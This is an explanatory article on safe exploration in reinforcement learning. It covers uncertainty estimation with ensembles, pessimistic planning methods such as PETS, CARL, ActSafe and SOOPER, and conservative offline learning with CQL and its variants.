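# Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning agents and pessimism for safe exploration

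## Why learning by trial and error is dangerous, and how uncertainty can help

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do by acting and observing what follows. The program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened: points in a video game, for instance, or distance flown without a crash. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, and the purpose of training is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Because an action can pay off long after the agent takes it, many agents also estimate values. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped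 DQN*, write it as

Q(s, a) = E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …],

where s is the current situation, a is the action, the r's are the rewards that follow, E stands for the expected (average) outcome, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less.

An agent starts out not knowing the values of its actions, so it has to explore, taking actions that do not currently look best to find out what they do. Some of those actions may be catastrophic, causing harm that cannot later be undone or made up for. Safe exploration is the problem of learning about an unknown environment without taking such actions. Uncertainty-aware agents address it by estimating both an action's value and how poorly their data support that estimate. A pessimistic agent then acts on a low estimate of the value instead of the average one.

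### What trial and error takes for granted

Common exploration methods do not account for danger. An "epsilon-greedy" agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and otherwise takes a random one. Other agents treat anything they have not yet tried as promising. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) observes that such exploration can do only limited harm in an Atari game, but a robot helicopter that explores this way could fly into the ground. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn et al., 2017) explains that a robot can learn the outcome of an action only by carrying it out, so it must experience some collisions to learn to avoid them.

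Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, a formal study of agents that can consult a mentor, that nearly all of learning theory assumes no single mistake does too much damage. In reinforcement learning, this usually means assuming either that no action has irreversible effects or that somebody resets the agent at the start of each episode. The usual performance measure, regret, relies on the same assumption. Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy, and theorists consider an algorithm good if its average regret per step goes to zero. A crash that loses 1,000 points adds only 0.001 to the average over a million steps. This measure is sensible for a game, but a robot that wrecks itself on the tenth step has no later steps over which to average the loss.

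An agent is asymptotically optimal if its behaviour eventually becomes as good as the best possible, whatever environment it is in. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that such an agent must try everything infinitely often. Every conceivable event therefore either happens at some point or becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or ends up in a condition where it can no longer be destroyed, which they call incapacitation. The theorem assumes there is no permanent supply of near-maximal reward, since an agent that recognised such a supply could stop exploring.

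Engineers can forbid some dangerous actions in advance, for example by programming a helicopter to override its policy and climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues accept that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but they doubt that anyone could list every danger for an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation. They also think a little general knowledge should help an agent a great deal. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

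*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) put safe exploration on the standard list of AI safety problems, although it noted that the topic already had a sizable literature. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) defines the problem more broadly, as minimising the harm from an algorithm's learning process. It uses self-driving cars as its example because companies fine-tune their software on data from cars already on the road. It traces the accidents it examines mainly to people's neglect of safety procedures, which better uncertainty estimates would not have prevented.

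### Two kinds of uncertainty

An agent can be unsure of an outcome for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of a coin toss, where the odds on the next toss stay even no matter how many tosses one has watched. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data. Someone who speaks no Swahili might also give even odds on whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but could learn from a dictionary that it means head.

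The odds are the same in both examples, and the difference may not matter to an agent that must act immediately, but it matters a great deal to one that can wait, slow down or look for more information. If the outcome is random, more data will not make it less so, and the agent can only decide whether the odds are acceptable. If the agent merely lacks knowledge, it can be cautious until it learns more. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, warn that an agent unable to tell randomness from ignorance may keep choosing a noisy action to gain information that the action cannot provide.

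Whether uncertainty counts as randomness or missing knowledge depends partly on the model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two classes of object that overlap when a model has one measurement of each object but separate cleanly when it has a second, so the apparent randomness was due to a missing measurement. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) therefore call the distinction a modelling convention rather than a property of the data in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*.

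### How an ensemble measures ignorance

An ordinary neural network gives an answer for any input, including out-of-distribution inputs (those unlike its training data), with no sign that the answer may be unreliable. Training the network to output a variance as well does not help much. The variance is fitted to the noise in the training data, called aleatoric uncertainty, and Chua and colleagues note that it can take arbitrary values on out-of-distribution inputs.

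The usual remedy is an ensemble, a set of models trained for the same task. Bootstrapping can make these models differ. Suppose the agent has N records of actions and their consequences. Bootstrapping draws N records at random, returning each one before the next draw, so some records appear several times and others never. For large N, each new dataset lacks about 37 percent of the original records. The agent repeats this five times and trains a separate network on each dataset, starting from different random weights. The average of the five outputs is the prediction, and their standard deviation measures epistemic uncertainty.

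The five datasets contain similar evidence where records are dense, so the networks learn similar things there. Where records are sparse, one network's dataset may include the only relevant example while another's omits it. Farther out, no records constrain the networks, and each extrapolates in a way that depends on its starting weights and the randomness in its training. Disagreement therefore tends to grow with distance from the data, though the procedure doesn't guarantee this.

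An ensemble's random starting weights may matter more than resampling its training data. When Osband and colleagues trained game-playing ensembles on 49 Atari games, they were surprised to find that the agents did about equally well however much data the members shared, so they gave every member all of it. Many later ensembles skip resampling. Gillis and Trappenberg describe these "deep ensembles" as the de facto gold standard for uncertainty in deep learning. Ensembles commonly have five members, because each extra member helps less but adds just as much computation.

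If each of M members outputs a variance σ² as well as a mean μ, the two kinds of uncertainty separate neatly:

total variance = average of the σ² + variance of the μ.

The average of the members' own variances estimates the aleatoric part, and the spread of their means estimates the epistemic part.

### Optimism, averaging and pessimism

Suppose an agent uses five models to estimate the value of two actions. All five models estimate the familiar action's value at 1. Four estimate the novel action's value at 3, and the fifth estimates it at −5. The estimates for the novel action have a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 3.2. The table shows how four rules score the novel action, first with these estimates and then with all five estimates at 3.

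| Rule | Familiar action | Novel action, one model dissents | Novel action, all models say 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism (mean plus one standard deviation) | 1 | 4.6 | 3 |
| Averaging (mean) | 1 | 1.4 | 3 |
| Pessimism (mean minus one standard deviation) | 1 | −1.8 | 3 |
| Worst case (lowest estimate) | 1 | −5 | 3 |

When one model's prediction differs from the others', an agent that uses optimism or averaging picks the novel action, while an agent that uses either form of pessimism rejects it. A little pessimism is enough to change the choice, because subtracting more than an eighth of a standard deviation brings the novel action's score below 1.

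Optimism makes sense when mistakes do little harm. If the four models are right, the agent gains; if the fifth is right, the agent finds out and does not repeat the mistake. Averaging makes sense if the agent really faces a four-in-five chance of 3 and a one-in-five chance of −5, because the gamble then does better on average. But a differing prediction from one of five networks is not a calibrated 20 percent probability, and −5 may poorly represent an outcome that leaves the agent with no further choices. If the four models are right, a pessimistic agent forgoes 2 points every time it plays safe, and because it never tries the novel action, it may never collect the data that would correct the fifth model.

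An agent that learns while acting can test a high estimate of an action's value by trying the action, then lower the estimate if it proves wrong. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns its policy from a fixed set of recorded data without acting, so an overestimate can go uncorrected until someone deploys the policy.

That makes pessimism sound like the obvious choice for offline learning, but the theory is less clear-cut. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, studied the simplest version, in which an agent must pick one of k options from a record of past trials. Their rule scores option i as

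(average recorded reward of i) + α/√nᵢ,

where nᵢ is the number of recorded trials. A positive α gives optimism, zero gives averaging and a negative α gives pessimism. They prove that, for a suitable range of α on either side of zero, all of these rules have nearly the best possible worst-case regret. They also prove that no rule can be best in every individual problem.

Pessimism does well if the record has many trials of at least one good option. Optimism needs many trials of every option worse than some good one, which is harder to satisfy. If chance decides which 5 of 10 options the record covers thoroughly, the guarantee for pessimism is better than the guarantee for optimism with probability at least 251/252. This compares only upper bounds on regret, but Xiao and colleagues also ran simulations in which each rule won under the conditions that favour it. Their setting has no catastrophes,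 since every option's average reward lies between 0 and 1. Their argument for pessimism is therefore based on limited data, and the need to avoid irreparable harm is a separate argument.

### When all the models are wrong together

In the last column of the table, all five models predict 3. Suppose the true value is −5. Pessimism depends on the quality of the uncertainty estimate, and here the standard deviation is zero because the models agree, so there is nothing to subtract and every rule picks the novel action.

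This can happen in very simple conditions. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that bootstrapping gets uncertainty only from the data. If an agent has received only zero rewards, every resampled dataset contains only zeros, and all the models may learn to predict zero everywhere. They therefore add a second network, with fixed random weights, to each model. Training adjusts the first network until the sum of the two networks' outputs fits the data, so the models agree on what they have seen, while the fixed networks tend to keep their predictions different away from the data. Someone still has to choose how large the random functions should be, which helps determine how uncertain the agent appears.

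More recent work suggests that the problem also occurs outside contrived cases. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examines networks for graph data and finds that independently trained ensemble members converge to very similar predictions, even on shifted data where their errors grow. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which concerns networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that an ensemble never explicitly compares a new input with the training inputs. Engineers therefore have to check by experiment whether its members diverge on unfamiliar inputs.

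*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives the sharpest version of the objection. In its example, an environment has two places. All the training data come from the first, where outcomes are fair coin flips, and a hidden switch determines the outcome at the second. Uncertainty about the switch is epistemic, because a single observation at the second place would resolve it, but no amount of data from the first place will.

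An ensemble can miss this doubt completely. The best prediction for the second place is an even-odds hedge, and if training works well, every member converges to it. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on a slightly noisy version of the problem. Their disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats (a nat is a unit of information) during training, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368 nats. The members were not confidently wrong, since their shared prediction was still a hedge, but an agent that looked only at disagreement would have attributed all of the doubt to chance.

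Young's theorem on vanishing disagreement applies when training determines a single best predictor. With one fixed dataset and more parameters than data points, many different predictors fit equally well, so ensemble members do disagree. Young shows that for linear models, the size of this disagreement depends on the scale of the random starting weights. Doubling that scale quadruples the ensemble's variance, even though the data and the information available to the agent stay the same.

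In the two-place example, the agent can't safely learn by trial and error whether the second place is dangerous. Practising in the first place doesn't help it find out, and trying the second is the action it should avoid if that place is dangerous. The agent has to get the information from another source, as the person who buys the book about tigers does.

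## Robots that plan with ensembles: collision avoidance, PETS and their successors

An agent can explore an unfamiliar place more safely by moving slowly. A small drone that bumps slowly into a wall will probably survive, and it still learns where the wall is. Kahn and colleagues built a method around this idea. Their robot moves slowly where it cannot predict collisions well, so its first collisions happen at low speed, and it speeds up as its predictions become more certain.

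### Slowing down when unsure

The robot chooses its movements by model predictive control. At every step it predicts the outcomes of many short plans, carries out only the first action of the best one, and then plans again from where it ends up. In simulation, a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) compared 190 straight flights at constant speed at each step, looking 1.2 seconds ahead. Because the robot replans so often, it can drop a bad plan as soon as a new camera image reveals the mistake.

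Each plan gets a cost, and the robot follows the cheapest:

cost = task cost + P × k × speed²

The task cost grows as the robot departs from its target speed. P is the estimated probability of a collision during the plan, and k is a constant that sets how much collisions matter. Speed is squared, so a crash at twice the speed counts four times as much.

To estimate P, a neural network takes in a camera image and a plan and outputs a score, f. The logistic function L(y) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ) then turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1. A bootstrapped ensemble supplies several scores instead of one. Kahn and colleagues add further variation with dropout, which switches off a random selection of each network's units every time it makes a prediction. The cautious estimate is

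P = L(mean of f + λ × standard deviation of f),

where λ sets how cautious the robot is.

If every network gives a score of −3, the estimated probability of a collision is 0.05. If the scores still average −3 but have a standard deviation of 4, and λ is 1, the sum inside the brackets is 1 and the estimate rises to 0.73. This makes the collision part of the cost about 15 times as large. The robot would have to fly at roughly a quarter of the speed to bring it back down, so slow plans now have a lower cost than fast ones.

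The formula adds the standard deviation before applying the logistic function because the function maps every score below about −5 to nearly zero. Networks whose scores ranged from −5 to −15 would therefore seem to agree if one compared only their probabilities.

Kahn and colleagues first had the simulated quadrotor fly forward at a target speed of 0.5 metres per second in a space with one cylindrical obstacle. They trained it for 20 iterations of 20 flights each and ran each experiment with five random seeds. With λ at zero, the quadrotor came close to its target speed by the end of training but crashed at high speed during training. With λ above zero, it crashed at lower speeds, but a large λ left it short of the target speed at the end.

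The extra term seems to help by making the drone more cautious where uncertainty is high, rather than slower everywhere, at least in this one simple scene. A control experiment replaced the standard deviation with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer and made the drone worse at its task. A constant of 100 made it much safer but greatly reduced its performance. Raising k without accounting for uncertainty did not help either.

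The real-world tests were smaller. A Parrot Bebop 2 quadrotor had to fly around a single obstacle at 1.6 metres per second. Its training started with six demonstration flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes. During training the pilot took over whenever a crash was imminent, and the algorithm counted each takeover as a collision. Over five repetitions, the drone had substantially fewer collisions with λ = 2 than with λ = 0, especially at high speed, but it took longer to approach the target speed and its final performance was worse.

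Experimenters let a one-tenth-scale toy car crash at full speed, and it had 13 percent fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second when it accounted for uncertainty. This is weak evidence because each setting was run only twice. Both versions of the car finished almost 70 percent of their final drives without a collision.

Kahn and colleagues warn that their method depends strongly on accurate uncertainty estimates. If the estimates are too low, the robot may crash at speed, and if they are too high, it will be "perpetually scared" and perform badly. The method also requires that failures do less harm at lower speeds, as when a robot hits a wall. Slowing down does little for a robot that is about to roll off a cliff.

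### PETS: learning more from less data

Kahn's robots already had a rough model of their own motion and only had to learn where collisions happen. PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), a planning method from Chua and colleagues, learns the motion model from data. The model is an ensemble of five neural networks trained on bootstrapped data. Given the current state and an action, each network predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. The variance captures aleatoric uncertainty, and disagreement among the networks captures epistemic uncertainty.

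To judge a plan, PETS makes 20 copies of the robot's current state, called particles, and assigns each to one of the five networks. The network predicts a range of next states for the particle, PETS draws one at random, and the process repeats until the end of the plan. Small differences can compound, so the particles may be far apart after a few steps. In one version, each particle keeps the same network throughout, which makes it possible to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart. Particles that share a network differ because of randomness, while the averages for different networks differ because of missing data.

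PETS scores each plan by its total reward, averaged over the 20 particles. It then draws new plans similar to the ones that scored well, and after several rounds it carries out the first action of the best plan. It adds the data from each trial to the training set for the next.

PETS was designed to learn from less data. Model-free algorithms, which use no dynamics model, often need enormous amounts of experience, while earlier algorithms that planned with neural networks learned quickly but ended up performing worse. On the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, PETS matched two leading model-free algorithms, using 8 times fewer samples than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times fewer than Proximal Policy Optimization.

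Chua and colleagues also compared four types of model. Ensembles of probabilistic networks did best on every task except cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. A single probabilistic network came second, an ensemble of networks that didn't predict variances came third, and a single network of that kind came last. The choice of model mattered more than the method of moving particles through it.

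PETS models its uncertainty in detail, but it is not pessimistic, because it scores each plan by averaging the predicted results. If one of the five networks predicts a disaster, four of the 20 particles crash, and good results for the other 16 can outweigh them. In the earlier gamble, where four models predict a value of 3 and the fifth predicts −5, PETS would score the gamble at 1.4 and choose it over a safe 1. Accounting for uncertainty still makes PETS less likely to choose a plan that scores well under only one flawed model, but it needs another mechanism to protect against rare disasters.

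### Adding caution to the planner

*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) changed how plans are scored. Its method, CARL, first trains the ensemble in a range of simulated environments where crashes do no harm, such as driving simulations with cars of different widths. It then plans cautiously while adapting to an unfamiliar environment, such as one with a wider car.

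They tried two kinds of caution. The first scores a plan by the worst half of its particles. In the gamble above, the worst ten particles are four at −5 and six at 3, which average −0.2, so the agent would choose the safe option. The second trains the ensemble to recognise catastrophic states as well, and subtracts a penalty from the plan's score that grows with the share of models predicting a catastrophe.

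The second version worked better. On a half-cheetah with a disabled joint, it earned a reward of about 1,400, compared with nearly 1,200 for the same planner without caution and 750 for the worst-half rule. When a simulated hand had to rotate two balls in its palm, the planner dropped them more often with the worst-half rule than with no caution at all, so low reward is evidently a poor stand-in for danger. When cartpole's poles were much longer than in training, even the second version failed in nearly every episode and only delayed the failure.

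Later methods give the agent a reward and a separate cost at each step, for instance a cost of 1 for touching an obstacle. The agent must maximize reward while keeping the expected total cost of an episode within a limit, d. This is a weaker requirement than avoiding catastrophe altogether. If wrecking the robot has a cost of 100 and d is 1, a policy that wrecks it in one episode out of a hundred stays within the limit.

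*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija et al., 2025) combines pessimism about cost with optimism about exploration. Its agent keeps a set of dynamics models that are plausible given its data, and it may use a policy only if the policy's cost stays within budget under the worst of them. At first, it chooses the permitted policies whose outcomes it is most unsure of. The data it collects rule out some of the models, so more policies qualify as safe under those that remain. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent stops exploring for its own sake and pursues the reward.

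The exploration phase is necessary because the best policy may lie outside the set that the agent can initially show to be safe. An agent that only maximized reward might never collect the data it needs to reach that policy. The agent must also start with at least one safe policy, because no method can guarantee safety without prior knowledge. Given such a policy and some conditions on how smooth the dynamics are, As and colleagues prove that with high probability the agent stays within budget in every episode. They also prove that it finds a nearly optimal policy, among those it can safely reach, in a finite number of episodes.

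To test whether the pessimism matters, As and colleagues removed it. Over ten episodes of swinging up a pendulum and a cartpole, the full method had no safety violations, while the version that planned with its average model broke the safety limits. The full method's caution also lowered its final reward. These experiments used Gaussian processes, statistical models whose uncertainty can be calculated exactly but which are hard to scale up. For harder tasks with camera images, they used an ensemble of neural networks. Because a newly initialised network cannot yet predict what is dangerous, they first gave every agent 200,000 steps of practice in which safety did not count, which a real robot would have to do somewhere harmless. After this warm-up, their agent broke the limits far less than its competitors did.

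### SOOPER: exploring with a safe policy to fall back on

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method that starts from a policy that is safe but not very good, which might come from an imperfect simulator or recorded data. The agent tries to improve on this "prior" policy and returns to it whenever a new action looks too risky.

Before each action, the agent adds up three things:

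- the cost it has already incurred in the episode;
- the cost it expects if it takes the proposed action and then follows the prior policy;
- a penalty for epistemic uncertainty along the way.

The agent adds the cost it has already incurred, the further cost it expects and a penalty for uncertainty, which it estimates with an ensemble like the one in PETS. If the total is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the prior policy chooses. Suppose the budget is 5, the agent has already incurred a cost of 2, and it expects a further 1.5. In a familiar state the penalty might be 0.5, which gives a total of 4, so the agent goes ahead. In an unfamiliar state the penalty might be 2, which gives a total of 5.5, so the prior policy chooses instead. This example leaves out discounting, which makes later costs count for less.

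The agent learns in simulated episodes inside its own dynamics model, where it can try dangerous behaviour without consequences. A simulated episode ends when the prior policy would have taken over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that the prior policy would have earned from there. It therefore learns to avoid the handover only when it can safely do better. The agent also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain states, so it explores while it works on its task. ActSafe explores in a separate phase that is not tied to the task, and performance during that phase can be arbitrarily poor.

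Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within budget in every episode, including the first. They also prove that its average regret per episode, measured against the best safe policy, shrinks towards zero. The budget limits the harm in any single episode, which a low average could hide.

The proofs assume that the environment's dynamics are smooth, with known limits on how sharply they can change, and that the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped). The prior policy must be safe under every model that the agent initially considers plausible, and from any state its expected cost must be no higher than the best safe policy's. The hardest assumption to check is that the true dynamics always lie within the model's error bars. An ensemble of neural networks doesn't guarantee this, and if its members are wrong in the same way, the agent may go ahead when it should have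 fallen back. Wendl and colleagues report that the estimates were reliable in their experiments, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that the assumption always holds.

SOOPER stayed within budget throughout training on all five simulated tasks where it was tested, using prior policies trained under somewhat different physics from those the agent would face. On each task, it was the best or about equal to the best of the methods that stayed within budget. It also stayed within budget when it controlled a cartpole from 64-by-64-pixel images, and when its prior policy came from 2 million recorded steps of a navigation task.

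One test used a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cost of hitting a tyre was the car's kinetic energy, which grows with the square of its speed, like the cost in Kahn's formula. The prior policy came from a physics-based simulator of the car. Across five runs, SOOPER stayed within its cost budget throughout learning and ended with roughly twice the prior policy's reward. In a second version, the prior policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving, and the car again improved without exceeding its budget.

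In further experiments on cartpole, a larger uncertainty penalty kept the agent within budget more reliably, while smaller penalties gave higher rewards. Random disturbances to the agent's actions, of up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, violated the method's assumption about noise, but the agent still stayed within budget on every task. In a navigation task, Wendl and colleagues also tried a hand-written rule that brakes when the agent gets into danger. This kept the robot safe, but the robot learned more slowly than it did with a prior policy that already had some ability to reach goals.

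SOOPER still relies on someone resetting the agent between episodes. Its guarantee limits the expected cost of an episode but does not separately limit the chance of entering a particular dangerous state. Wendl and colleagues list both as open problems. These gaps are serious for catastrophic actions, because a wrecked robot cannot start the next episode.

### When caution gets in the way of learning

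Kahn's "perpetually scared" robot has a counterpart among methods that learn how dangerous actions are directly, without planning through a dynamics model. These methods train a safety critic, a network that estimates the future danger an action will lead to. A critic trained on few accidents tends to underestimate danger, so some designers deliberately raise its estimates. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe But Not Sorry* that if this makes every action look dangerous, the critic's estimates barely indicate which changes to the policy would make it safer, and learning stalls.

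The Uncertain Safety Critic raises its cost estimates more where they are uncertain, and doubles the increase where the predicted cost is above average. It measures uncertainty by how much a given example would change the critic's parameters, so it does not need an ensemble. A second step moves the estimates for the most uncertain actions towards those for similar actions with low uncertainty.

The table shows the average reward and cost per episode in the six simulated tasks. High rewards and low costs are better.

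| Task | No safety critic (reward / cost) | Conservative critic (reward / cost) | Uncertain Safety Critic (reward / cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 6.57 / 1.05 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 8.74 / 5.36 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 7.51 / 10.30 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach | −4.36 / 8.19 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
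| HalfCheetah | 5.71 / 21.82 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

Bethell and colleagues report about 40 percent fewer safety violations on CarButton1 with their selective critic than with no safety critic. The uniformly conservative critic achieved a slightly lower cost on that task, but also a lower reward. Across the six tasks, the selective critic had a lower cost than the conservative one on five and a higher reward on four, although many of the cost differences are small compared with the variation in the results.

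The clearest evidence for their explanation comes from CarGoal2, where they compared each critic's map of danger with the true one. The error in the map's slopes, which set the direction in which the policy moves, was 1.95 for the conservative critic, 0.58 for an ordinary critic and 0.10 for theirs. But better slopes did not remove the trade-off between safety and reward. On HalfCheetah, leaving out the step that adjusts the most uncertain estimates raised the reward from 3.76 to 6.64 but tripled the safety cost.

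## Conservative Q-Learning: pessimism when learning from recorded data

An offline agent that learns from logs of human driving, for example, causes no accidents during training, but it can't check its value estimates by trying actions. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by lowering the estimates for actions that are more common under the learned policy than in the data.

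### Why missing actions look too good

A Q-value, Q(s, a), is the value of action a in situation s, as defined earlier. The Q-function is the table or neural network that gives these values.

Each record contains a situation s, an action a, the reward r, and the next situation s′. To learn from it, the agent looks up its current estimate for a′, the action its policy would take in s′, and calculates a target:

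target = r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

It then moves Q(s, a) towards the target. The reward comes from the data, but the second term is the agent's own estimate, and nobody may ever have taken action a′ in that situation.

Suppose the data lack three of the actions available at s′, and each is really worth 10. Without data on them, the network estimates their values as 7, 10 and 13. These estimates are right on average, but training pushes the policy towards the highest one, so the policy picks the action valued at 13. If γ is 0.9, the target for the previous action is 2.7 too high. That action's inflated value then enters the target for the action before it, and the error spreads backwards through the data.

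No trial corrects the mistake, so the policy keeps moving towards whichever actions the network overrates most.

### How Conservative Q-Learning works

Most earlier offline methods kept the learned policy close to the behaviour in the data. This usually required a separate model of that behaviour, which is hard to build when the data come from many people or policies. Other methods estimated how uncertain each Q-value was, but Kumar and colleagues note that offline learning needs very accurate uncertainty estimates and that these methods had generally not performed well.

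Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) changes how the agent trains the Q-function. The agent minimises

½ × average of (Q − target)² + α × (average Q under the learned policy − average Q under the data).

The first term is the usual prediction error. The second lowers the Q-values of actions the learned policy favours and raises those of actions in the data, and α sets the strength of this effect.

If the Q-function is a simple table, with a separate entry for every situation and action, the result of each update is

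new Q = target − α × (policy probability / data probability − 1).

Here is an example with α = 1. The rare action's target is inflated by the kind of error described above.

| Action | Target | Data probability | Policy probability | New Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 10 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 10.8 |
| Rare | 12 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5 |

The policy takes the rare action eight times as often as it appears in the data, so that action's value drops by 7. The common action's value rises slightly because the policy takes it less often than it appears in the data. The agent now prefers the common action.

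The update lowers the average Q-value under the policy from 11.6 to 6.2 but leaves the average under the data unchanged at 10.2, so it doesn't make the agent pessimistic about everything. The correction shrinks as the policy moves back towards the data, and vanishes when the two match. If the targets stayed at 10 and 12, the policy with the highest corrected average would still take the rare action 19 percent of the time.

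The formula is only approximate with a neural network, because changing one Q-value also changes others. The main version of CQL lowers a "soft maximum" of the Q-values, which is like an average but depends mostly on the highest values. This version adds only about 20 lines of code to a standard algorithm.

### What the guarantee covers

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy's estimated value in every recorded situation is no higher than its true value. The proof requires that:

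- the agent applies the penalty to the same policy whose value it is estimating;
- every action has some chance of appearing in the data;
- α is large enough to outweigh the errors that come from limited data.

The α needed for the bound falls as the dataset grows. The basic proof is for value functions stored as tables. Kumar and colleagues extend it to linear models and some neural networks, but leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work. In practice the policy changes during training, and the bound then also requires it to change slowly.

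The second condition is awkward for a method meant to handle actions missing from the data. The tabular formula divides by an action's probability in the data, so it gives no finite value for an action that never appears. A neural network can still produce a value for such an action, but the basic theorem doesn't cover that case.

The guarantee applies to the policy's average value, not to each action. In the example, the common action's estimate ends up at 10.8, although its true value may well be 10. Kumar and colleagues also analysed a stricter version that leaves out the push upwards. This version gives a lower bound on every action's value, but it underestimates the values of policies by much more.

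CQL does not estimate uncertainty explicitly. Its correction depends on the ratio of two probabilities, so it is the same whether the rare action accounts for one record in ten or a million in ten million. The rule that Xiao and colleagues studied adjusts an option's score less as the number of trials grows, but CQL users have to account for the amount of data when they choose α.

CQL penalises departures from the data rather than harm, so an agent can learn unsafe behaviour from unsafe data. If the common action in the table were tailgating and the rare one were keeping a safe distance, with a true value of 12, the arithmetic would be the same and the agent would learn to prefer tailgating. Crashes in the data would lower the target for tailgating if the reward counted them, but the recorded drivers may have avoided crashes by luck.

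Kumar and colleagues prove a "safe policy improvement" result, where "safe" refers to reward. The result limits how much less reward the new policy can earn than the recorded behaviour, but it doesn't show whether that behaviour was dangerous. SOOPER, which can start from a policy learned offline, therefore has to assume separately that the policy is safe.

### How well it worked

In 2020, Kumar and colleagues tested CQL on D4RL, a collection of recorded datasets for simulated robots, and on recorded Atari gameplay. D4RL scores run from about 0 for a random policy to about 100 for an expert, and the Atari results are game scores. The table gives some of the strongest and weakest results.

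| Dataset | Best other method tested | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot), random and expert data | 11.1 | 110.5 |
| Walker2d (two-legged robot), medium-quality data | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| AntMaze, large maze | 0.0 | 15.8 |
| Robot hand turning a pen, human demonstrations | 34.4 | 55.8 |
| Robot hand turning a pen, partly imitated data | 56.9 | 40.3 |
| Robot hand moving a ball, human demonstrations | 0.0 | 0.35 |
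| Q*bert, 1% of the data | 383.6 | 14,012.0 |
| Seaquest, 10% of the data | 3,936.6 | 3,674.1 |
| Asterix, 10% of the data | 189.2 | 156.3 |

CQL's biggest gains on the simpler robots came from datasets that mixed good and bad policies. On data from a single policy, it roughly matched the best earlier method. It was the only method to make real progress in the medium and large mazes, though it scored only about 15 in the large ones. On the pen data produced partly by imitation, it did worse than copying the recorded actions.

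Kumar and colleagues also tested a common safeguard against overestimation, training an ensemble of Q-functions and using the lowest estimate. They trained policies on three hopper datasets and compared each policy's predicted value with the reward it earned. On the dataset that mixed medium-quality and expert data, the lowest of two estimates was 3.7 million too high, and the lowest of 20 was still about 24,000 too high. On the medium-quality data, the lowest of 20 was 885,000 too high. CQL's estimates were 7 to 43 too low.

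These results show that taking the minimum over an ensemble can fail badly when errors feed back into the targets, but they don't rule out every use of ensembles in offline learning.

### How much pessimism is too much?

The choice of α strongly affects the policy. In the worked example, with the targets held at 10 and 12, the best policy after the correction takes the rare action all the time if α is 0.1, 19 percent of the time if α is 1, and 11 percent of the time if α is 10. The agent can't find out whether the rare action really is worth 12 without acting, so a large α risks underusing a good action and a small α risks leaving an error uncorrected.

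Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that CQL is often too pessimistic and too sensitive to α. Their method, CPQL, keeps the penalty but changes the target. CQL's target combines one recorded reward with an estimate of what the learned policy would earn afterwards. CPQL also computes targets that use two or more recorded rewards before the estimate, then takes a weighted average of all the targets, with weights set by a number λ between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, the one-step target gets half the weight, the two-step target a quarter, and so on. In their experiments, Kim and Oh stopped at five steps.

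The longer targets contain more real rewards, and they pull the Q-values towards those of a mixture of the recorded behaviour, with weight λ, and the learned policy, with weight 1 − λ. The learned policy's errors therefore matter less, so a smaller α is enough. Kim and Oh prove that, with a suitable α, this mixture performs at least as well as the recorded behaviour, but the guarantee does not cover the learned policy on its own.

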